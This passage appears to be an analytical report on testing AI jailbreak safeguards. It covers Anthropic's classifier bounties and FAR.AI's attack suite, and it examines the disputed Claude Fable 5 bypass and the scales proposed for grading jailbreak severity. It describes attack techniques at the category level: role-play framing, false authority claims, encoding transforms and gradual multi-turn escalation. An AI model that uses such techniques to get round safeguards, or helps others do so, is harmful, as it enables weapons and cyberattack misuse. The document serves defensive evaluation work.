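The comparison would be uncertain even with more finds, because Anthropic changed the test along with the classifiers. For the two systems with cascades, it replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants sample questions with their rubrics. It also raised the top reward to $35,000, paying more for universal attacks and less for partial ones. Better guidance and a larger prize would tend to produce more finds. Lower rewards for partial attacks could produce fewer, since an attack that answers only six of the eight questions still counts as high-risk. The new questions could have raised or lowered the rate.

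The systems also guarded different models. The first generation protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two systems Claude Opus 4, and the last Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues think this difference mattered little between the first two systems, because the 2025 results suggest that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. That argument is weaker for the last system, because its probe reads the guarded model's activations.

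Even the number of queries counted depends partly on the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues counted queries only from participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to leave out people who were using the free access for other purposes. A stricter classifier could push more participants above 5%, which would raise the query count and lower the discovery rate.

The paper also reports how long successful attacks took to develop, a measure with the same problems as Redwood's search times. The only high-risk attack on the final system took 30 hours by its finder's estimate.

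### Experts outside the bounty

No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade in 569,000 queries. An earlier abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* described the cascade as the production system and cited this result as evidence of protection. According to a footnote in the later version, experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools.

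The bounty result was true, but it measured what those participants managed, not what the strongest available attackers could do. Cunningham and colleagues make the same claim for the final system, based on about a third as many queries. They thank three outside organisations for testing various versions but do not report how the final system performed against the experts who broke its predecessor.

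Anthropic gave government testers direct access to classifier scores, which helped the testers refine their attacks, according to *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

### A month of shadow deployment

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the final system in shadow deployment on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, recording its decisions without acting on them. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% overall, which is fewer than one in a hundred of the exchanges the probe passed on.

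A shadow deployment is a good way to measure flag rates and compute use before a classifier affects users. This system would flag about 500 of every million queries. Since those flags include every false positive, the false positive rate can't be much above 0.05%. The flag rate doesn't measure how many of the 500 were correct or how many harmful exchanges the system missed, so people would have to label samples of both flagged and unflagged traffic to estimate those figures. Attackers also had no reason to adapt to a classifier that was not yet blocking them.

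Anthropic's summary describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, an 87% drop from the original system. In the paper, it is the share of all queries flagged, including harmful ones. The 87% comes from comparing the 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, which was an increase in refusals across a sample of 5,000 conversations. That increase, about 19 conversations, was not statistically significant and came from classifiers that covered only chemical weapons.

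The probe's refusal rate was 0.050%, about 32% lower than the 0.073% rate of the first-generation system that Cunningham and colleagues built for their own comparison, but about 39% higher than the two-stage cascade's. Its main benefit was therefore that it used little compute, and Anthropic accepted slightly more refusals than with the cascade.

### The classifiers in production

Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards in May 2025. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, describes a continuing bounty with eight questions about biology, rewards of up to $45,000 and more than 100 active participants a month. Before changing the classifiers significantly, the company generally runs a separate bounty on the new version.

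By February 2026, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak that the public could easily find. Bounty participants and outside testers had found others privately, and the company had fixed all but the most recent, though the fixes took longer than it had hoped. That delay matters as much as the discovery rate, because attackers can reuse a weakness found once in 200,000 queries until it is fixed. Anthropic had also given less priority to offline monitoring, which uses slower, more capable classifiers to detect jailbreaks afterward, because it had not found the results actionable enough.

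Anthropic moved the threshold again for Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, accepting more false positives by widening the margin of harmless requests that its classifiers block as a precaution.

Some of the most serious failures were unrelated to the classifiers' judgement. In the first bounty, a programming error caused one apparent universal jailbreak by letting up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Anthropic now sends identical test prompts to Claude on different cloud platforms to check that each blocks the same content.

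Those checks did not prevent a much larger gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports on the company's August 2026 risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the blocking classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to Claude and rate it. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced roughly 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so there were no flags to review.

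Anthropic later had a newer Claude model search the human side of these conversations. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, nearly all from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the 62 that came from neither, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic still raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low", and said the discovery made other unknown gaps more likely.

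## FAR.AI's shared attack suite: four language models under the same tests

Anthropic changed the questions, the rewards and the guarded model between its bounty rounds, so its own systems are hard to compare with each other and harder still to compare with another company's. In July 2026 FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit in Berkeley, published *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which reports the results of running the same set of attacks on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. The researchers used the interface that each company sells to programmers, so they tested each model's training to refuse together with any classifiers around it.

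### From 67 techniques to 1,500 attacks

Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, and sorted them by the part each plays in an attack.

| Category | Techniques | Role in the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Core strategies | 23 | Carry the harmful request, for example inside a role-play |
| Augmentations | 21 | Add pressure to comply, such as a false claim of authority |
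| Transforms | 17 | Change the form of the text, for example by encoding it |
| Follow-ups | 6 | Send a fixed second message after the first answer |

An attack consists of one core strategy, any number of augmentations, at most one transform and sometimes a follow-up. These rules allow more than 100 million combinations. The researchers wrote their own versions of the techniques because companies tend to patch prompts that circulate widely. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) supports that choice. In its tests, standard jailbreak templates barely raised the share of unsafe answers from some recent models, and one model gave fewer unsafe answers with them than without.

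The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, spread evenly over the 23 core strategies, with about 43 attacks for each. An experienced red-teamer then built another 500 by hand, adding augmentations, transforms and follow-ups that had worked well in the past. These 500 also had to cover the core strategies evenly.

All 1,500 attacks are static. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive searches because running one for every attack and request would have cost too much. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, says the suite is deliberately not the hardest possible test.

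### The harmful requests and the grader

The suite has 360 attacker goals, which are the harmful requests that an attack tries to get answered. They are split evenly between chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half state a harmful purpose openly. The other half ask for technical information that is harmful whatever purpose the user gives, so an attack cannot succeed on them just by disguising the user's intention.

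Timm and colleagues first sent each of the 360 requests ten times with no attack. Grok 4.5 answered 15 of them at least once, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Claude Fable 5 answered none. Nearly all the later successes therefore depended on the attacks.

A language model graded every answer on how far it complied, whether it addressed the request, and how many of the harmful details on a checklist it contained. An answer had to pass all three tests to count as a successful attack. FAR.AI's staff labelled 600 answers themselves and found that the grader had wrongly passed 2.3% of the failed attempts and missed 23.6% of the successful ones.

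Missed successes matter a lot because the suite counts an attack as a universal jailbreak only if it succeeds on at least 75% of a domain's requests. If the grader missed 23.6% of every attack's successes, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fail to qualify. The miss rate may differ between attacks, since the researchers mostly sampled equal numbers of apparent successes and failures. The rate is also unknown for the two strongest companies, because the 200 answers sampled from Claude and GPT models included no real successes.

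The checklists came from answers by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an openly available model that the researchers had jailbroken. An answer can therefore pass without containing anything an attacker couldn't already get from an open model. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how accurate the answers were or how much they would actually help. Other studies' success rates are not a useful comparison. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) notes that widely used graders define success differently.

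### Three stages of testing

Running 1,500 attacks on 360 requests and four models would take 2.16 million tests. Timm and colleagues saved most of that by dropping weak attacks early, separately for each model and domain:

1. They ran every attack on 8 requests per domain and kept it if it succeeded on at least 4.
2. They ran the survivors on 24 new requests and kept those that succeeded on at least 12.
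3. They ran the remaining attacks on all 72 requests in the domain. An attack that succeeded on at least 54 counted as a universal jailbreak.

The first stage takes 240,000 tests. Its pass mark is below the final 75% so that a good attack is less likely to fail by chance on a small sample. If results on different requests are independent, an attack with a true success rate of 75% has a 97% chance of passing the first stage, and one with a rate of 10% has a 0.5% chance. The last stage reuses the 32 requests from the first two, which slightly inflates the scores of the attacks that reach it. Scoring them only on the other 40 requests would remove this bias.

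### Results for the four models

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |

These counts include an attack if it was universal in at least one domain. On Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random attacks and 77% of the expert's met that standard. The expert's attacks were stronger but mostly exploited the same weak points. Across the ten combinations of domain and susceptible model, the success rates of the two sets had a rank correlation of 0.93.

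Finding an attack on Grok 4.5 that is universal in at least one domain cost $58 on average. The paper's cost estimates list no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models, so FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is misleading when it says that $58 bought an attack that worked across every domain.

Biology is also where Gemini and Grok had the most filtering in front of the model. When the researchers sent the requests with no attack, Google's service blocked at least 97% of the biological ones before the model generated anything, but none of those about cyberattacks, explosives or nuclear and radiological weapons. Grok's service blocked over 80% in biology and none in explosives or cyber. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the filters made the difference. OpenAI's service blocked few requests about chemistry or explosives before the model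 responded, yet the researchers found no universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol in those areas, so its other safeguards must have stopped the attacks.

### What no successes in 1,000 random attacks can show

Suppose that a randomly drawn attack has a chance p of being a universal jailbreak. The chance that none of 1,000 draws is one is (1 − p)^1000. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

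After 1,000 failures each against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of the attacks in FAR.AI's random distribution are universal jailbreaks for either model. If the share were any higher, a run of 1,000 failures would happen less than 5% of the time. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit for n draws is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

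A limit of 0.3% still allows for many universal attacks: in a space of 100 million combinations, it is 300,000. The limit also covers only attacks that the grader and the three stages would identify as universal. If they identified half of the real ones, the limit would double to 0.6%. For a single core strategy, which had only about 43 random attacks, the limit is about 7% rather than 0.3%.

The rule gives no limit at all for techniques outside the 67, or for an adaptive attacker, who does not draw attacks at random.

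The 500 expert attacks can't be added to the random ones to claim a limit of 3/1,500, or 0.2%. The rule needs random draws from a defined set, and the expert chose attacks by judgement. Another expert would have chosen differently, so there is no wider set whose success rate the 500 can estimate. The results on Grok 4.5 show how different the two sets of attacks are. All 500 expert attacks failed on each of the two strongest models, which is still good evidence, arguably better than the failures of the random attacks, because the expert attacks did so much better elsewhere.

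### From a success rate to a price

The average cost in the table is the money spent on queries divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. For Grok 4.5, 63 jailbreaks at an average of $58 each imply a total of about $3,700. *TRACE* (2026), a study of jailbreaks over several turns, defines cost the same way, as the average budget per request divided by the success rate.

If testers find no universal jailbreaks, they can't estimate the cost of finding one by dividing the total cost by the number found, but the rule of three gives a lower bound. If testing an attack costs c dollars on average, and p is the probability that a random attack is a universal jailbreak, finding one costs c/p on average. After 1,000 failed attacks, p is probably below 0.003, so the cost is probably above 333c, or a third of what it cost to test all 1,000. There is no upper bound, because p could be zero.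 A tester who ran 10,000 random attacks without success could report a lower bound ten times as high for the same safeguards.

FAR.AI's bound of $14,200 comes from a more elaborate formula that includes the rule of three. The figure is the same for every model and domain where FAR.AI found nothing, including biology on Grok 4.5, so it doesn't show whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to attack. Timm and colleagues write that an attacker "will have to spend at least" this much, but the formula gives a lower bound only on the average cost, and a lucky attacker can pay less. If the average were exactly $14,200, about 7% of attackers would succeed within their first $1,000 of spending.

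The elaborate formula models an attacker who tests each attack on 8 requests, confirms the promising ones on about 100 more and stops at the first universal jailbreak. Outside biology, this attacker would pay $102 to $206 on Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. Without the quick first test, the attacker would pay about five to eleven times as much. The models rank in the same order by this measure as by average cost, but the domains rank differently. For example, Cyber is Grok's cheapest domain by average cost, at $24, but the most expensive of its four susceptible domains for the modelled attacker.

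One reason may be that this formula corrects for attacks that are nearly copies of each other. It measures the overlap between two attacks as the number of techniques they share divided by the number in either, leaving out any that every attack has. For n equally effective attacks, the effective number is n² divided by the sum of all the overlaps, counting each attack's overlap with itself as 1. Ten attacks that overlap by half count as

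10² / (10 + 90 × 0.5) ≈ 1.8

The formula then multiplies the cost by 10/1.8, or about 5.5. The effective number is a reasonable guide to how many separate weaknesses a developer has to fix. It is less convincing as part of a price, because an attacker drawing at random will hit one of ten near-copies as often as one of ten unrelated attacks. The press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) counts 448 "distinct" universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, but they are distinct only as combinations, not as 448 separate weaknesses.

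The dollar cost of an attack also depends on what the company charges for its model. If Google halved its prices, Gemini would cost half as much to break, even with the same safeguards. The figures exclude the attacker's time and the cost of building FAR.AI's tools.

*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) avoids the dependence on prices by counting the arithmetic operations an attack needs and plotting the risk of success against the total. By this measure, making a model larger protected it well against gradient attacks, which need a lot of computation, but hardly at all against templates, which need little. The computation needed to attack a single model varied up to about fivefold between categories of harm. *Fair ASR* (2026) instead gives every attack the same number of calls to the target. An operator who can close accounts after suspicious requests will probably care more about calls than computation.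 For a closed model, outsiders can count calls and dollars exactly but can only estimate operations.

### Why 67 techniques are not 67 independent tests

Attacks that share a technique tend to fail together. A classifier that learns to decode one encoding may stop every attack that uses that encoding, whatever the core strategy. Many of the 67 techniques also rely on the same principle, so a long list of techniques can be less varied than its length suggests.

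This matters most when a developer uses such a suite for both training and testing. If he trains a classifier on 80% of the 1,000 random attacks and tests it on the rest, each core strategy supplies about 35 training attacks and 9 test attacks. A good result then shows that the classifier recognises new combinations of techniques it has seen, but not that it would recognise a new technique.

To estimate that, he has to hold out whole families of attacks. He could remove every attack built on five of the 23 core strategies, train on the rest, test on those five, and repeat with different strategies until he has held out each one once. He should put strategies that work by the same principle in the same group, even if the suite lists them separately. He should also choose the threshold without using the held-out attacks, since setting it is part of fitting the classifier.

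Core strategies are easy to hold out because each attack has exactly one. Augmentations are harder because an attack can combine several. If each appeared in half of the attacks, holding out three would leave only an eighth of the attacks for training.

Even then, the sample of families is small. If none of 23 strategies breaks a classifier, the upper bound from the rule of three is still about 12% of strategies. That bound assumes the 23 are a random sample of everything attackers might invent, which they are not. As with attacks on image classifiers, the worst result for any held-out family is more useful than the average.

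FAR.AI did not train the safeguards it tested, but the companies may have trained them on the same public techniques that FAR.AI used, which could partly explain the clean results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted version of the paper, so the attacks it says it deliberately held back will help with later rounds. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. A later model could therefore do much better on the 2026 suite without being any better at stopping new families of attack.

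### What single-turn tests miss

Attacks in FAR.AI's suite consist mostly of one message, though some add a follow-up whose wording is fixed in advance. A person would instead read the model's answer before deciding what to ask next. In November 2026 Anthropic criticised tests built on single prompts, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Anthropic's example is a user who gradually presents a romance scam as an attempt to find a partner for a widowed relative. Each question may look harmless, but together they reveal a plan to target vulnerable people. Anthropic recommends having a language model play the user and failing the tested model if any of its answers in the conversation is inappropriate.

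Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, ran both kinds of test on 15 closed models for Cisco, which sells security products, and found that the two kinds ranked the models differently. The table uses figures from SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*. Cisco's conversations averaged 4.8 prompts, so the last column shows how often at least one of 4.8 independent single-turn tries would succeed.

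| Model | Attack success rate, single-turn | Attack success rate, multi-turn | Expected from 4.8 independent tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.1% | 88.3% | 86% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% | 16% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% | 99% |

For Grok and Claude, extra tries alone could account for the whole increase. GPT-5.4 did about twice as badly as expected from extra tries alone, and Nova Micro resisted conversations better than single prompts. The comparison is rough because real tries are not independent and the two tests used different prompts.

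*Beyond Binary Labels* offers better evidence that conversation itself weakens safeguards. When its testers revealed a harmful purpose gradually, the share of unsafe answers per turn kept rising as the conversation went on. That share would have stayed flat if each turn were just another try with the same chance of success. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan's later Frontier Hazard Tracker also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

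### Objections from the companies' side

FAR.AI shared its draft with the companies for factual corrections and security fixes, but the published paper includes no replies from them. Google or SpaceXAI could reasonably object that some of the requests, especially in chemistry and explosives, have legitimate uses. The outside experts who reviewed the technical requests partly disagreed about these two domains. Timm and colleagues respond that the four models, when asked whether each request was harmful, answered yes or refused to reply in all but one of 1,440 cases.

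A company could also object that jailbroken answers are often wrong. Timm and colleagues cite recent research in which this loss of quality disappears as models become more capable. Cunningham and colleagues had measured large losses on Claude Opus 4 with two attacks, so the loss probably depends on the attack as well as the model. Neither objection explains why the same requests and attacks produced hundreds of universal jailbreaks on two models and none on the others.

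### FAR.AI's minimum standard and GovAI's proposal

FAR.AI also turned the suite into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets it if no known or easily found attack built from these techniques can reliably get usable help with the covered weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI chose techniques that other companies' deployed safeguards already resist, so failing shows that a model lacks protection known to be feasible. Passing shows much less, and FAR.AI calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

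The standard doesn't measure how often a service blocks harmless requests. Anthropic's service blocked all 360 harmful requests before Claude Fable 5 generated anything, but a service that blocked every question about chemistry would score equally well on the chemistry requests. A company could improve its ranking by lowering its blocking thresholds and refusing more students and researchers.

In *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, proposes that companies report false positive rates on harmless prompts alongside results on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk. Companies would also report how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs when they do. GovAI recommends stricter safeguards as models become more useful for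 biological misuse, and special access for vetted scientists whose legitimate work the safeguards would otherwise block.

GovAI's proposal covers only biology, and it is a reporting framework rather than a ready set of attacks like FAR.AI's. But it would have companies report on each major way they deploy a model, because the same model can have different safeguards on different platforms. FAR.AI tested the models only through their APIs, so its results would not reveal a gap like the one on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

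## Claude Fable 5: a disputed bypass and how to grade its severity

FAR.AI counted how many of its attacks broke each model, but a company or government that learns of a single jailbreak has to decide how serious it is. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about one reported jailbreak, and Claude Fable 5 went offline for about 18 days.

### The order and the suspension

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was available to the public and had classifiers to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few trusted partners for defensive work.

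According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export control order at 5:21 pm on 12 June. The order barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter.

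On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* (Tom's Hardware) counts 18 days until the controls were lifted, so the public waited 19 days for Fable 5 to return.

Nobody disputes these events, but the reason for the order is less clear. Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern. Most public information about the finding behind the order comes from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which says that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards. Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one.

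*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives a somewhat different account. It says researchers at several other companies were also involved, and that the order came after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. Anthropic does not mention any earlier request to do either, and said on 12 June that the government had given it only "verbal evidence".

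### How serious was the finding?

Anthropic called the finding narrow and said the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. It later reported that three other models, including the older Claude Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. According to CNAS, the government said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner", and the severity was still contested in late June.

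Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that these particular outputs gave an attacker little help. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because a method demonstrated on easy vulnerabilities might also work on hard ones. To find out, testers would have to try it on vulnerabilities that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but it describes no such test.

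Anthropic also says the technique gave access only to routine defensive work that its classifiers block as a precaution. That description fits the search for vulnerabilities better than the exploit code, since Anthropic's own rules put exploit development in a category that Fable 5 should block. The company could reply that exploit code poses little danger if any current model can write it.

Some outside commentary took Anthropic's side. The newsletter post *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final* doubts that the concerns about Fable 5 were well founded and says the Amazon team's example shows too little familiarity with what AI can already do in cybersecurity.

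Anthropic also objected to the recall itself. It argued that every company's safeguards have narrow jailbreaks, so a rule that one such jailbreak justifies a recall would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. The argument works against a rule that any jailbreak is enough, but not against an official's belief that this one was serious.

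Anthropic said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and FAR.AI found none in 1,500 attacks in July. But CNAS, citing Anthropic's documentation, notes that the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Both accounts can be true if that jailbreak worked on too few kinds of request to count as universal.

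### The same request from a defender and an attacker

Suppose a company's security engineer and an attacker paste in the same program and ask for its weaknesses. A classifier that reads only the text gives both requests the same score, so no threshold can stop the attacker and let the engineer through. If 1,000 people send this request and 10 of them are attackers, blocking it stops 10 attackers and 990 defenders. More training data won't help, because the requests differ only in who is asking and whether the program's owner has agreed. An attacker can also falsely claim to have permission.

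In a post published after the model's return, Anthropic divides cyber requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised break-ins), exploit development | Block until Anthropic can limit access to users it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other models can find | Allow many, but block a large share as a precaution |
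| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing malware | Allow, apart from false positives |

Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities that other widely available models can find, because defenders gain more than attackers when someone reports and fixes a known type of flaw. But it wants to block searches for complex vulnerabilities that usually only top experts find. A classifier therefore has to estimate how hard a vulnerability is to find, possibly before anyone knows it exists.

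The right label also drifts when another company releases a better model, even if users keep sending the same requests. If only Fable 5 could find a vulnerability in June but several models can by December, the request to find it would move from the high-risk category to the low-risk one.

### The safety margin and its cost

Anthropic responds to this uncertainty by having Fable 5's classifiers block a wide range of probably harmless requests, which it calls a safety margin. It also trains the model to refuse harmful requests, controls access, and analyzes misuse afterward. For that analysis, it requires customer data to be kept for 30 days.

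When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the system notifies the user and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. If the block was a false positive, the user still gets an answer, but a weaker one. An attacker may also get help from Opus 4.8, within the limits of its own safeguards, but this is consistent with the aim of withholding only what weaker models can't do.

Anthropic's two posts on the return give no false positive rate. XOOMAR's *95% of Claude Fable 5 Sessions Put AI Safety on Trial* reports a figure from launch: at least 95% of early sessions never fell back to the older model. The remaining sessions, at most 5%, include both correct and false flags, for biology as well as cybersecurity. If each session contained 20 requests and flags were independent, a 5% fallback rate per session would mean about 0.26% of requests were flagged. Security professionals probably see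 a much higher rate than average.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes how a classifier moved the author from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 while he was looking for recent research on jailbreaks.

Before the relaunch, Anthropic trained another classifier to block the behaviour in the Amazon report. Anthropic says this classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that what gets through may lack the detail an attacker needs. The 99% figure is a static result for one known technique. Anthropic also says the new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but doesn't say how many more.

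Resilient Cyber writes that NIST's CAISI verified the 99% figure. Anthropic says only that CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

### Anthropic's four criteria

If every model has jailbreaks, their existence alone can't be the reason for a recall or an emergency fix. Anthropic drafted its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to give companies and governments a common way to describe how severe a jailbreak is. The levels run from CJS-0, "informational", to CJS-4, "critical", and each is meant to be several times more serious than the last. A grader scores each jailbreak on four criteria and adds the scores.

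Capability gain measures how far one successful use takes an attacker beyond the tools and information already available. The top score of 4 is for expert-level output, or for help that greatly speeds up experts, where misuse would have severe consequences. Unreliable output scores lower because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the parts that work. If the gain is zero, grading stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

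Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell just before that date would have given attackers something new. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

Breadth is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack that the technique works for. A technique that works for only one vulnerability scores zero. Breadth matters partly because cyberattacks, like weapons projects, often take several steps.

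Ease of weaponisation measures the effort needed to turn a known technique into a working attack. It concerns skill with language models, while capability gain concerns skill in cybersecurity. A technique scores high if it works on the first or second try and low if it takes expert prompting and many retries.

Discoverability measures how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public technique gets full marks, while one that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets zero. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a middle step for techniques that an ordinary red-teaming effort would find.

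The total sets a severity level that graders can raise but not lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak has already produced something dangerous in itself, such as a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software. They might also raise it if no quick fix exists or if the jailbreak is worse when combined with another one.

### Two invented reports

Suppose a developer receives two private reports. In report A, a researcher gets the model to help with a blocked task involving one vulnerability. The method takes dozens of careful tries and saves a novice some time, but an expert would gain nothing. In report B, a researcher spent four months developing a single method that works on most blocked cyber tasks, usually on the first try, and greatly speeds up expert work.

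| Criterion | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Low, since it helps only novices | High, since it speeds up experts |
| Breadth | Zero, since it works on one vulnerability | High, since it works on most blocked tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | Low | High |
| Discoverability | Zero | Zero |

Report A is near the bottom of the scale. If weaker models can do the same task equally well, its capability gain is zero and it drops to CJS-0. If the vulnerability is new and critical and affects software that most banks run, a grader could raise the level despite the low total.

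Report B scores high on three criteria and zero on the fourth, discoverability. If someone posts the method online, it gets full marks for discoverability too. It then resembles an example that Mitchell says Anthropic rates CJS-4, a public prompt that disables a model's safeguards across many offensive tasks. The score rises even though the method and the model haven't changed, so a developer that waits for the higher score before starting on a fix will start too late.

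On Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding offered no capability gain and would be rated CJS-0. A shared scale would not have settled the dispute by itself, because the two sides disagreed about the capability gain. Someone still had to measure it, preferably with access to the technique and several other models for comparison.

### What other scales would measure

CNAS proposes four criteria, three of which roughly match Anthropic's breadth, capability gain and discoverability. The fourth, depth, measures whether a jailbreak works for one exchange, a whole conversation or a long task that an agent carries out alone. Depth is worth adding because a jailbreak that fails after the first answer is of limited use to someone who needs help with twenty steps.

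0DIN, which runs a jailbreak bounty independently of the model developers, had already published a scale that also scores how accurate, detailed and usable the answers are. 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* requires an answer to score at least 70% in one of its test cases to earn a bounty, but suggests that someone judging a safeguard consider a lower threshold, such as 20%. An answer that scores too low for a bounty can still reveal a weakness worth fixing.

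Resilient Cyber calls Anthropic's criteria a solid foundation but says graders should also consider where the model is deployed. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot. The article cites CVSS, a 0-to-10 severity score for software vulnerabilities. Organisations used it for years to decide what to fix first, even though it did not show whether anyone was exploiting a flaw. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced its CVSS-based rules with a method that gives more weight to context.

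### Who should do the grading

A developer has a reason to give its own failures a low severity grade. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that companies like to advertise how well their models withstand outside testing, so admitting to a serious jailbreak hurts their reputation. They want developers to publish their grading rules and let researchers appeal to an independent expert. A company's leaders would have to approve any decision to overrule that expert, and the company would publish how often this happened.

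Another dispute in June was over what counts as a jailbreak. A well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got useful information on sensitive topics from Fable 5 and posted screenshots. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this did not demonstrate a jailbreak, because a true jailbreak has to bypass the core safeguards and provide meaningful help. Anthropic may be correct, but outsiders could not verify its claim.

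Researchers have the opposite incentive, since credit and payment often rise with severity, so an outside grader would help both sides. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce reported jailbreaks, test them on models from several companies and match the response to the severity, from patching the flaw to withdrawing public access. Resilient Cyber prefers an industry body and suggests the scoring project at OWASP, a software-security organisation. Resilient Cyber's author acknowledges that he is a founding member of that project.

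### Reporting a jailbreak

The Fable 5 episode did improve one reporting channel. Anthropic opened an unpaid programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform through which companies receive vulnerability reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe its terms as unusually open. Anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish the finding after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and tell other companies whose models have the same weakness.

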